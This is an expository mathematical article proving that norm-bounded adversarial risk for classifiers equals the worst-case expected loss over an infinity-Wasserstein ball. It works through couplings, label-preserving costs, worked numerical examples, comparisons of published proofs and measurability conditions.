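# Norm-bounded adversarial risk as worst-case risk over an infinity-Wasserstein ball

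## Adversarial risk, Wasserstein distances and distributional robustness

Norm-bounded adversarial risk is a machine-learning model's expected loss when an adversary may move every input by a distance of at most ε, which is usually small. A theorem connects this risk to optimal transport by showing that it equals the largest expected loss over all data distributions within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the original one. Because the theorem restates changes to single inputs as changes to the whole distribution, it links the study of attacks on neural networks to distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research that goes back to the 1950s.

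### Loss, risk and adversarial examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and $y$ is its label, such as "cat". A loss function $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on an example. The zero-one loss is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy, a common training loss, varies smoothly with the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The expected risk is the average loss over examples drawn from a probability distribution $P$, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(x,y;\theta)]$.

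In practice $P$ is unknown, so training uses a sample of $n$ pairs. The empirical distribution $P_n$ assigns probability $1/n$ to each pair in the sample, so the expected risk under $P_n$ is the average loss on the sample. The definitions below apply to both $P$ and $P_n$, and the term "nominal distribution" can refer to either.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, causing a model that classified the original correctly to get it wrong. A norm measures the size of the change $\delta = x' - x$. Two common choices are the maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ε-ball around $x$ is the set of all points $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, and its shape depends on the norm. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally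 Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values that usually run from 0 to 1. The maximum norm lets all 784 change by 0.1 at once, for a Euclidean length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 lets one pixel change by 0.1 only if all the others stay the same.

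Adversarial risk replaces each input by the worst point in its ε-ball and then takes the average:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x', y; \theta)\Big].$$

The supremum (sup) is the largest value of the loss on the ball, or the least upper bound if no point attains it. The label $y$ stays fixed, on the assumption that so small a change in the input does not change the correct label. Adversarial training chooses $\theta$ to minimise $R_\varepsilon(\theta)$. In practice, it does this on the training sample, with an approximate search for the worst $x'$.

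Staib and Jegelka call the adversary in this formula pointwise because it can perturb each input by up to ε, independently of the others. If a perturbation of size ε/2 is enough to fool the model on one image, the adversary cannot spend the remaining ε/2 on another.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Wasserstein distances compare two distributions by how far probability mass must be moved to turn one into the other. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) picture the distributions as two piles of sand. A coupling, or transport plan, specifies what share of the sand at each point in the first pile goes to each point in the second. Formally, a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of a pair of random points $(Z, Z')$ with marginals $P$ and $Q$, meaning that $Z$ on its own follows $P$ and $Z'$ on its own follows $Q$.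 The set of all couplings is $\Gamma(P, Q)$.

The simplest couplings come from maps. If $Z$ follows $P$ and $T$ is a function that sends each point to a new place, the distribution of $T(Z)$ is the pushforward of $P$ under $T$, and the pair $(Z, T(Z))$ is a coupling of the two distributions. A map sends all the probability at a point to a single place, so it cannot turn a unit of probability at 0 into half a unit at −1 and half a unit at 1. This requires mass splitting, which couplings in general allow.

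For a distance $d$ between points and a number $p \ge 1$, the p-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

It takes the p-th-power mean of the distances moved and looks for the coupling that makes this mean smallest (inf, the infimum, is the mirror image of the supremum). With $p = 1$ it is the ordinary average distance, and with $p = 2$ the root mean square. The infinity-Wasserstein distance puts a maximum in place of the mean:

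$$W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)} \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma} d(Z,Z').$$

The essential supremum, ess sup, is the smallest number that the distance moved exceeds with probability zero. It is a maximum that ignores events of probability zero, such as drawing one particular point from a continuous distribution.

A small case shows how these distances differ. Let $P$ put probability 1/2 on the point 0 and 1/2 on the point 10 of the number line, and let $Q$ put 1/2 on 1 and 1/2 on 13. One number determines a coupling here: the amount $t$, between 0 and 1/2, that goes from 0 to 1. The rest of the mass at 0 must go to 13, an equal amount must go from 10 to 1, and the remaining $t$ goes from 10 to 13. The mean p-th power of the distance is therefore

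$$t\,(1^p + 3^p) + \big(\tfrac12 - t\big)(13^p + 9^p),$$

which is smallest at $t = 1/2$, where everything at 0 moves by 1 and everything at 10 moves by 3. This gives

$$W_1 = \frac{1+3}{2} = 2, \qquad W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1+9}{2}} \approx 2.24, \qquad W_\infty = 3.$$

The same coupling is best for $W_\infty$, because any coupling with a smaller $t$ moves some mass all the way from 0 to 13. The distance increases steadily between the last two values; for instance, $W_{10}$ is about 2.80. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for every pair of distributions, $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows and tends to $W_\infty$. A higher power gives longer moves more weight in the mean, and in the limit only the longest move counts.

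The amount of mass that moves farthest does not affect $W_\infty$. If all the probability sits at 0 and 1% of it moves to 3, then $W_1$ is 0.03 and $W_2$ is 0.3, but $W_\infty$ is 3, the same as if all of it had moved. Kuhn and colleagues also give an equivalent description of $W_\infty$ without couplings, which they credit to Givens and Shortt (1984). $W_\infty$ is the smallest $r$ such that, for every set $B$, $Q$ puts no more probability on $B$ than $P$ puts on the points within distance $r$ of $B$. In the example with four points, the set $B = \{13\}$ has probability 1/2 under $Q$, and the nearest mass under $P$ is at 10, so $r$ must be at least 3.

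### Distributionally robust optimization

The Wasserstein ball of order $p$ and radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q) \le \varepsilon$. Because $W_p$ rises with $p$, the balls of a given radius shrink as $p$ rises, and the infinity-Wasserstein ball is the smallest. The distribution obtained by moving 1% of the mass of $P$ a distance of 3 is in the 2-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3, but it is in the infinity-Wasserstein ball only if the radius is at least 3.

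Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, looks for the decision with the best worst case over a set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly followed Scarf and considered all distributions with given moments. Such sets are crude, since very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, and some of those distributions are implausible in the light of the data. Later authors turned to neighbourhoods of a nominal distribution, whose radius they can shrink as data accumulate, and the Wasserstein ball is one such neighbourhood. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the problem is to minimise the Wasserstein robust risk

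$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

The adversary here is distributional: it may replace the nominal distribution by any other in the ball. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) sets this adversary beside the norm-bounded one as two separate threat models, each with its own formula, and uses the name "adversarial risk" for both. In both models the adversary acts last, with the trained parameters in view. The equality says that the two formulas give the same number when $p = \infty$:

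$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x', y; \theta)\Big] = \sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

### Keeping the labels fixed

The distributions on the right-hand side are distributions of labelled examples, so the Wasserstein distance needs a distance between pairs $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. On the left-hand side only inputs move. To match it, the right-hand side uses a label-preserving cost:

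$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

Any coupling that changes labels with positive probability then has infinite cost, so a ball of finite radius contains no distribution that can be reached only by such couplings. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, use this cost for classification. They argue that in many image tasks, such as the ImageNet competition, the sample images are correctly labeled. For regression, where $y$ is a number and may be noisy, they replace the infinite cost of changing a label with $|y-y'|$.

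Assigning an infinite distance to label changes matters most when $p$ is finite. Suppose instead that changing a label counted as a move of length 1, and let ε be 0.1. An adversary with a 1-Wasserstein ball could then flip the labels of 10% of all examples without changing any pixels, because the average distance moved would be 0.1. It could flip 1% with a 2-Wasserstein ball and none with an infinity-Wasserstein ball, where no single move may exceed 0.1. For $p = \infty$, any label-change distance above ε therefore has the same effect as an infinite one.

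The label-preserving cost also fixes the class proportions. If 30% of examples are cats under the nominal distribution, 30% are cats under every distribution in the ball, however large ε is.

### The norm on inputs and the order of the distance

The theorem uses two distances, both often marked with the symbol ∞. The norm between inputs measures the size of a change to a single image. The Wasserstein distance between distributions has an order $p$, which determines how the changes to different images are combined. The norm and the order can be chosen independently. Staib and Jegelka write $q$ for the norm and $p$ for the order, and most of their experiments pair the maximum norm with the finite orders 2, 3, 4 and 7. The combinations below assume fixed labels and the best coupling.

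| Norm on inputs | Order $p = \infty$ | Order $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | No pixel of any image changes by more than ε | The largest pixel change in each image has a root mean square over images of at most ε |
| Euclidean norm | No image moves by a Euclidean length of more than ε | The Euclidean length moved has a root mean square over images of at most ε |

The equality with adversarial risk holds throughout the column for $p = \infty$. Adversarial training against Euclidean or maximum-norm perturbations is therefore an infinity-Wasserstein problem, provided that the same norm defines the ε-ball and the Wasserstein distance. In the column for $p = 2$, the images share one perturbation budget, so an adversary can perturb some images more by perturbing others less.

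### Where the result comes from

In a short paper for the 2017 NIPS conference, Staib and Jegelka presented the result to a machine learning audience as "AT is a special case of DRO", where AT stands for adversarial training. They show that, for every order $p$ from 1 to infinity, adversarial risk is at most the Wasserstein robust risk of the same radius, with equality at $p = \infty$. Adversarial training is therefore DRO over an $\infty$-Wasserstein ball, while DRO with a finite $p$ generally allows a stronger adversary.

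Operations research had the corresponding formula by the same year. Gao and colleagues state it as a preliminary lemma for the empirical distribution. For a function $h$ and data points $\hat z^1, \dots, \hat z^n$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[h(z)] = \sup\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(z^i) : \|z^i-\hat z^i\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } i\Big\}.$$

Each constraint on the right involves only one data point, so the $z^i$ can be optimized separately. If $h$ is the loss and the labels are fixed, the right-hand side is the adversarial risk on the sample.

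The lemma rests on a theorem from earlier in 2017, in Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Dependence Structure* (2017). They sought decisions that hold up when the dependence between random quantities, such as the returns on different assets, is only partly known. They limited both the ordinary Wasserstein distance from the nominal distribution and a second transport distance that compares ranks. When the second distance has order infinity, their formula lets each nominal point move only within a fixed region around it. Gao and colleagues obtain their lemma by setting the first limit to infinity, which removes it.

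Machine-learning papers have since restated the equality, often in an appendix. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for a general distribution $P$ and a loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses it as the main tool in an argument about poisoned training data, and calls adversarial training "equivalent" to DRO over the infinity-Wasserstein ball. This is Staib and Jegelka's claim with the order of the distance specified.

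## Why the two risks are equal

The equality holds for each fixed choice of model parameters θ, so we write $\ell(x,y)$ for $\ell(x,y;\theta)$. The proof consists of two inequalities. The first holds because some distribution in the Wasserstein ball has an expected loss equal to the adversarial risk, and the second holds because no distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss.

### Statement

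**Theorem.** Let the inputs lie in a closed subset $\mathcal{X}$ of $\mathbb{R}^m$ and the labels in a finite set. Suppose that $\ell$ is non-negative and, for each label, upper semicontinuous in $x$. Then for every nominal distribution $P$ and every $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{X},\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x',y)\Big],$$

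where $W_\infty$ uses the label-preserving cost. Some distribution $Q^*$ in the ball attains the supremum, and $Q^*$ is the pushforward of $P$ under a map.

A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at points approaching it, so at a jump it takes the higher value. Every continuous loss is upper semicontinuous. The condition ensures that the loss has a maximum on each ε-ball, but the two risks are equal under weaker conditions too. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the permitted inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, the adversary cannot raise a white pixel above 1.

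### A distribution that reaches the adversarial risk

For each example $(x,y)$, let $T(x,y)$ be a point of the ε-ball around $x$ where the loss for label $y$ is largest. Ties can be broken in any way that makes $T$ measurable, so that its values have well-defined probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues cite a standard selection theorem for the existence of such a $T$. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution of $(T(x,y),y)$ when $(x,y)$ follows $P$.

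Pairing $(x,y)$ with $(T(x,y),y)$ gives a coupling of $P$ and $Q^*$. This coupling changes no label and moves no input farther than ε, so $W_\infty(P,Q^*)\le\varepsilon$. The expected loss under $Q^*$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(T(x,y),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big] = R_\varepsilon.$$

The robust risk is a supremum over a set that contains $Q^*$, so it is at least $R_\varepsilon$.

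The same map gives the inequality for finite $p$. If no input moves farther than ε, the p-th-power mean of the distances is also at most ε, so $Q^*$ lies in the p-Wasserstein ball of radius ε for every finite $p$. Staib and Jegelka use this argument for finite orders.

The map $T$ depends on the label as well as the input. One annotator may label a smudged digit as a 1 and another as a 7, and the displacement that maximizes the loss for one label may not maximize it for the other.

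### No distribution in the ball does better

Now let $Q$ be any distribution with $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. We need a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ that moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$. Because $W_\infty$ is defined as an infimum, the definition directly gives only a coupling $\gamma_k$, for each $k\ge 1$, that moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon+1/k$.

A compactness argument gives a coupling under which the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. The couplings of two fixed distributions form a compact set under weak convergence, which is convergence of the expectations of all bounded continuous functions, so some subsequence of the $\gamma_k$ converges to a coupling $\gamma$. For any fixed $m$, the pairs at distance at most $\varepsilon+1/m$ form a closed set, and $\gamma_k$ gives this set probability 1 once $k\ge m$. Because the set is closed, the weak limit $\gamma$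 also gives it probability 1. This holds for every $m$, so the distance under $\gamma$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a general theorem that some coupling always attains the infimum in the definition of $W_\infty$.

With this coupling the inequality takes one line. Write $(x,y)$ for the original example and $(x',y')$ for the moved one. Almost surely $y'=y$, because a change of label would have infinite cost, and $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$. The moved point is then one of the candidates in the maximum over the ε-ball around $x$, and

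$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x',y')] = \mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell(x',y')] \le \mathbb{E}_\gamma\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(u,y)\Big] = R_\varepsilon.$$

The first equality holds because the moved example follows $Q$, and the last holds because the original example follows $P$. Taking the supremum over $Q$ completes the proof.

A discontinuous loss shows why the exact bound ε matters. Suppose that all nominal mass sits at 0, that ε is 0.5, and that the loss is 1 for $x>0.5$ and 0 elsewhere. No point within reach has positive loss, so the adversarial risk is 0. For every larger radius, however small the excess, it is 1. A proof that used only the couplings $\gamma_k$ would bound the robust risk by 1 in this case, whereas the coupling $\gamma$ gives the correct bound of 0. (This loss is not upper semicontinuous, but the equality holds for it anyway.)

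The proof does not require the loss to be convex or differentiable, so it covers neural networks as well as linear models. Because the two risks are equal at every θ, the same parameters minimise both. The worst-case distribution $Q^*$ generally changes with θ.

### Why the adversary cannot trade between inputs

The distributional adversary seems to have more freedom than the pointwise one. It chooses a whole distribution, and it may send parts of one point's mass to different places. To see why this freedom is worth nothing at $p=\infty$, describe a coupling as a two-stage experiment: draw an example $(x,y)$ from $P$, then draw its new position $x'$ from a distribution $\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)$ that may depend on the example. The adversary's problem becomes

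$$\sup_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\int \ell(x',y)\,\kappa(dx'\mid x,y)\Big]$$

subject to $\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)$ putting all its probability within ε of $x$, for almost every $(x,y)$.

The objective is an average over examples, and the constraint applies to each example separately, so the adversary can solve the problem one example at a time. For a single example, the integral is a weighted average of losses over the ε-ball, which cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball. Splitting an example's mass among several points therefore never gives a higher expected loss than moving it all to a point of maximum loss, and it gives an equal one only if every destination attains that maximum.

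Since $W_\infty$ depends only on the longest move, the adversary does not save anything by leaving some inputs alone either.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare three adversaries that make these degrees of freedom explicit. One moves inputs by a fixed map for each label, another may randomise the move, and the last chooses a new distribution of inputs for each label within $W_\infty$ distance ε. Every map is a special case of a randomised move, and every randomised move of length at most ε produces a distribution in the ball, so their risks satisfy

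$$R_{\text{map}} \le R_{\text{random}} \le R_{W_\infty}.$$

Pydi and Jog prove that for upper semicontinuous losses all three risks equal the mean of the pointwise maxima. An adversary facing a fixed model therefore gains nothing by randomising or by choosing a whole distribution.

### The ball around a sample

For the empirical distribution $P_n$ of data points $\hat z^1,\dots,\hat z^n$, the separation is visible in the ball itself. A distribution $Q$ lies within $W_\infty$ distance ε of $P_n$ exactly when

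$$Q = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Q_i, \qquad\text{with each } Q_i \text{ confined to the ε-ball around } \hat z^i.$$

$Q_i$ describes where the coupling sends the probability $1/n$ that started at $\hat z^i$. The expected loss under $Q$ is the average of the expected losses under the $Q_i$, and each of these is at most the supremum of the loss over the ball around $\hat z^i$. The expected loss under $Q$ is therefore at most the average of these suprema, and it gets arbitrarily close to that average if each $Q_i$ is concentrated at a point in its ball where the loss is close enough to the supremum. This proves Lemma 1 of Gao and colleagues, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over $n$ moved points.

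The Wasserstein ball contains many distributions that do not consist of $n$ points. One of them spreads each data point's mass uniformly over its ε-ball, as random noise would. The lemma implies that none of these distributions gives a higher risk than $n$ well-chosen points. The lemma is also easier to prove than the general theorem, because choosing only $n$ points raises no measurability issues, and points that nearly attain the supremum suffice when no point attains it.

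Gao and colleagues also assume that the loss $h(z)$ grows no faster than the $q$th power of the distance from some fixed point. They need this assumption for finite $p$ because the worst-case loss can be infinite if $p<q$. At $p=\infty$, every data point stays in a bounded region, and the assumption only ensures that both sides of the equality are finite.

### Three points on a line

Let $P_n$ put probability 1/3 on each of the points 0, 1 and 3, let the loss be $x^2$ and let ε be 0.5. This example doesn't use labels.

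| Nominal point | Interval within reach | Worst position | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 12.25 |
| Mean | | | 3.33 | 4.92 |

The adversarial risk is 4.92. One worst distribution $Q^*$ puts 1/3 on each of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Matching the points in order moves all the mass by exactly 0.5, so $Q^*$ is in the ball, and its expected loss is

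$$\frac{0.5^2+1.5^2+3.5^2}{3} = \frac{14.75}{3} \approx 4.92.$$

Any other distribution in the ball is an average of three distributions, one on each interval in the table. Their expected losses are at most 0.25, 2.25 and 12.25, so no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above 4.92.

The adversary gains nothing by splitting mass. Sending half of the mass at 0 to −0.5 and half to 0.5 leaves the value at 4.92 because both positions give the same loss. Splitting the mass at 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 would reduce its average loss from 2.25 to 1.25.

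Moving the first point less and the last point further would raise the average loss, but the infinity-Wasserstein ball does not allow it. Moving the first point to 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowers its loss by 0.09, while moving the last to 3.6 instead of 3.5 raises its loss by 0.71. The average distance moved would still be 0.5, but the largest would be 0.6, which puts the new distribution outside the ball.

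### What the label-preserving cost does

In the proof, the label-preserving cost ensures that $y'=y$ almost surely, so the loss of the moved example can be compared with the maximum at the original label. This cost also splits the problem by class, because a coupling that never changes a label consists of one coupling of inputs for each label. A distribution $Q$ therefore lies in the ball exactly when it has the same class proportions as $P$ and, within every class that occurs, its inputs are within $W_\infty$ distance ε of those of $P$. Pydi and Jog define the distributional adversary in this second form, with a separate ball for each label.

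Suppose instead that labels can move at a finite cost $c$, so that the distance between two examples is $\|x-x'\|$, plus $c$ if their labels differ. The proof still works, with the maximum now running over all labelled examples within distance ε. If $c>\varepsilon$, no label can change and the theorem stands as before. If $c\le\varepsilon$, the robust risk becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max\Big\{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y),\ \ \max_{y'\ne y}\ \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon-c}\ell(x',y')\Big\}\Big].$$

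The adversary can keep the label and move the input by up to $\varepsilon$, or change the label, which uses $c$ of the allowed distance, and move the input by up to $\varepsilon - c$.

If the relabelling cost is at most ε, the worst-case risk under the zero-one loss is 1 for every classifier, because the adversary can leave a correctly classified input alone and change its label to a wrong one. The risk is then useless for comparing models. With ε = 0.1, this happens at a relabelling cost of 0.1, but at a cost of 0.11 the adversary can't change labels, and the risk equals the ordinary adversarial risk.

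Letting labels move matters less in regression, where $y$ is a number and the distance can be $\|x-x'\|+|y-y'|$. Suppose the prediction is linear, $\beta^\top x$, the loss is the absolute error $|\beta^\top x-y|$, and inputs range over all of $\mathbb{R}^m$. If $y$ is fixed, the adversary can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ is the largest inner product of $\beta$ with a vector of length at most one. If $y$ can move too, the largest increase is $\varepsilon\max(\|\beta\|_*,1)$. Gao and colleagues, in their result on 1-Wasserstein balls, derive this maximum as the dual norm for the combined distance. The two increases differ only when $\|\beta\|_*<1$, because the adversary then gains more by changing $y$ than by changing $x$.

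### How the published proofs differ

Published versions of the equality serve different purposes and rest on different assumptions. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) use it in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* to derive a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any classifier that works from a given representation of the input. The equality is Theorem 1 in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019). The table compares the assumptions of six versions.

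| Version | Space and nominal distribution | Loss | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staib and Jegelka, Proposition 3.1 | Inputs with any metric, any distribution | No condition stated | Fixed by convention |
| Gao and colleagues, Lemma 1 | Sample of $n$ points | At most polynomial growth | Infinite cost of relabelling in classification |
| Khim and Loh, Lemma 22 | Euclidean space with an $\ell_p$ norm, any distribution | Continuous, or finitely many values | Fixed implicitly |
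| Zhu and colleagues, Lemma 3.3 | Inputs with any metric, any distribution | Zero-one | Ball around the distribution of inputs only |
| Kuhn and colleagues, Proposition 6.16 | Compact subset of Euclidean space, any distribution | Upper semicontinuous, nominal mean above −∞ | Not treated separately |
| Pydi and Jog, Theorem 4 | Complete separable metric space, any distribution | Upper semi-analytic, a wider class than Borel measurable functions | One ball for each label |

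Khim and Loh's lemma is in an appendix to *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*. All of these papers except Gao and colleagues', which cites a more general theorem, obtain the lower bound on the robust risk by moving inputs to their worst positions or by using a lemma proved that way. The papers differ mainly in how they prove the upper bound and how they treat the labels.

Staib and Jegelka argue for equality at $p=\infty$ in one sentence, which states that no point may move more than ε anyway and that "there is no reason to split mass." This is the separation argument in brief. A full proof must also bound the distributions that do split mass, which the coupling argument does without special treatment. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid the issue by representing the worst distribution as the result of a transport map, on the grounds that every coupling corresponds to one. That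 is false in general, because a map cannot split mass. They also assume without proof that a worst distribution exists. Using a coupling instead of a map, and proving the inequality for every distribution in the ball, avoids both problems.

Khim and Loh start from a sequence of couplings with bounds $\varepsilon+1/k$. They assert that the displacements $x'_k-x_k$ have a subsequence that converges almost surely because they are bounded. Boundedness is not sufficient for this, since any subsequence of independent coin tosses with values −1 and 1 almost surely switches between the two values infinitely often. Their conclusion still holds, because weak convergence of the couplings is enough for the proof, and compactness gives a weakly convergent subsequence.

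Two of the proofs have a problem with labels. Staib and Jegelka state that the adversary changes only inputs, but the transport cost in their appendix measures only the distance between inputs, so changing a label adds nothing to it. Read literally, this definition makes the robust risk under the zero-one loss equal to 1. Their inequality still holds under this reading, which increases only the larger side, but the equality at $p=\infty$ requires the cost itself to rule out label changes.

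Zhu and colleagues put the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of inputs alone and do not specify how a moved input $X'$ relates to the label $Y$. Suppose half the examples are at 0 with label −1 and half are at 10 with label 1. Swapping the two groups of inputs while leaving the labels in place does not change the distribution of inputs, so its $W_\infty$ distance from the original is 0. But a classifier that was perfect before the swap would now be wrong on every example. Their formula is correct if $X'$ must stay within ε of the same example's original input and the move may depend on the label. The move does depend on the label in their construction, although they write the map as a function of the input only.

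Kuhn and colleagues reach the upper bound by duality instead of following a coupling. They describe the ball by a cost of 1 for every move longer than ε and 0 for every other move, with a total budget of zero. Attaching a price $\lambda\ge0$ to this cost gives, for every $Q$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{\|z-Z\|>\varepsilon\}\big\}\Big],$$

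where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible points and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As λ rises, long moves stop paying, and the right-hand side falls to the adversarial risk.

In the three-point example, let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the interval from −10 to 10, on which the loss is at most 100. From the point 0, the adversary can get 0.25 by staying within reach or $100-\lambda$ by jumping to an end of the interval, so jumping has no advantage once $\lambda$ reaches 99.75. The thresholds for the other two points are lower, 97.75 and 87.75, so the bound is 4.92 for every $\lambda \geq 99.75$.

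This proof needs compactness, but the theorem does not. On the whole real line, $x^2$ is unbounded, so the increase from a long enough jump exceeds any finite penalty, and the right-hand side is infinite for every λ. The coupling argument still gives 4.92.

Their proposition covers classification even though it measures distance by a norm on $\mathbb{R}^d$, which cannot be infinite between examples with different labels. One can encode the labels as values of an extra coordinate and scale that coordinate so that any two labels are more than ε apart. Then no move of length at most ε changes a label, just as if the distance between labels were infinite.

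## Conditions on the loss and the space of inputs

The theorem in the last section assumes an upper semicontinuous loss and a closed set of inputs in $\mathbb{R}^m$. The two risks are equal under much weaker conditions, but the proof then needs more care. The worst-case loss may have no well-defined mean, an ε-ball may contain no point that maximizes the loss, and there may be no coupling that attains the infimum in the definition of $W_\infty$.

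### Whether the worst-case loss has a mean

Adversarial risk is the mean of the worst-case loss

$$S_\varepsilon\ell(x,y)=\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y).$$

This mean exists only if the nominal distribution assigns a probability to every set of the form $\{S_\varepsilon\ell>t\}$. A distribution on $\mathbb{R}^m$ assigns probabilities to the Borel sets, which are the sets built from open sets by repeated complements and countable unions. A loss is Borel if $\{\ell>t\}$ is a Borel set for every $t$. The worst-case loss is a supremum over uncountably many points and need not be Borel even if $\ell$ is.

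For the zero-one loss, fix a label and let $A$ be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. The adversary succeeds at $x$ exactly when $x$ lies in the Minkowski expansion $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, the union of all closed ε-balls centred at points of $A$. Other losses also reduce to Minkowski expansions, because $\{S_\varepsilon\ell>t\}$ is the expansion of $\{\ell>t\}$ for every threshold $t$.

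Pydi and Jog construct a Borel set in $\mathbb{R}^3$ whose expansion is not Borel. They start from a Borel set $S$ in the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection $S_1$ onto the first coordinate is not Borel; such sets are known to exist. They then bend the square into a half-cylinder around the first axis by sending $(s,u)$ to $(s,u,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-u^2})$, and take $A$ to be the image of $S$. The squared Euclidean distance from the point $(t,0,0)$ on the axis to the image of $(s,u)$ is

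$$(t-s)^2+u^2+(\varepsilon^2-u^2)=(t-s)^2+\varepsilon^2,$$

which is at most $\varepsilon^2$ only if $t=s$. The expansion of $A$ therefore meets the axis exactly in $S_1$, so it cannot be Borel. With one-dimensional inputs and ε > 0 the problem does not arise, because the expansion of any set is then a countable union of intervals.

The usual remedy is to work with the universally measurable sets, a larger class than the Borel sets. A set is universally measurable if, for every distribution $P$, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of $P$-probability zero, so every distribution gives it an unambiguous probability. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) shows that expansions of Borel sets have this property. The expansion of $A$ is the projection onto $x$ of the set of pairs $(x,a)$ with $a\in A$ and $\|x-a\|\le\varepsilon$. This set of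 pairs is Borel, and projections of Borel sets are universally measurable.

Pydi and Jog extend the remedy to upper semi-analytic losses, for which every set $\{\ell>t\}$ is analytic, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set. These include all Borel losses, and their worst-case losses are also upper semi-analytic. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) prove in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* that on $\mathbb{R}^d$ the worst-case loss is universally measurable whenever the loss is. The original version of *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* claimed this for sets in every metric space, but the extended version corrects that error.

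Pydi and Jog also consider Lebesgue-measurable error regions in $\mathbb{R}^d$, which differ from a Borel set only within a set of zero volume. They show that the set of points at distance exactly ε from $A$ has zero volume. If $e$ is such a point and $r$ is small, moving a distance of $r/2$ from $e$ towards a nearly closest point of $A$ leads to the centre of a ball of radius $r/4$ whose points are all closer than ε to $A$. Every point of the set therefore has, within distance $r$ for every small $r$, a ball of radius $r/4$ that misses the set, and a set with this property has zero volume. The expansion of $A$ contains every point closer than ε to $A$ and none farther than ε, so it differs from an open set only within a set of zero volume.

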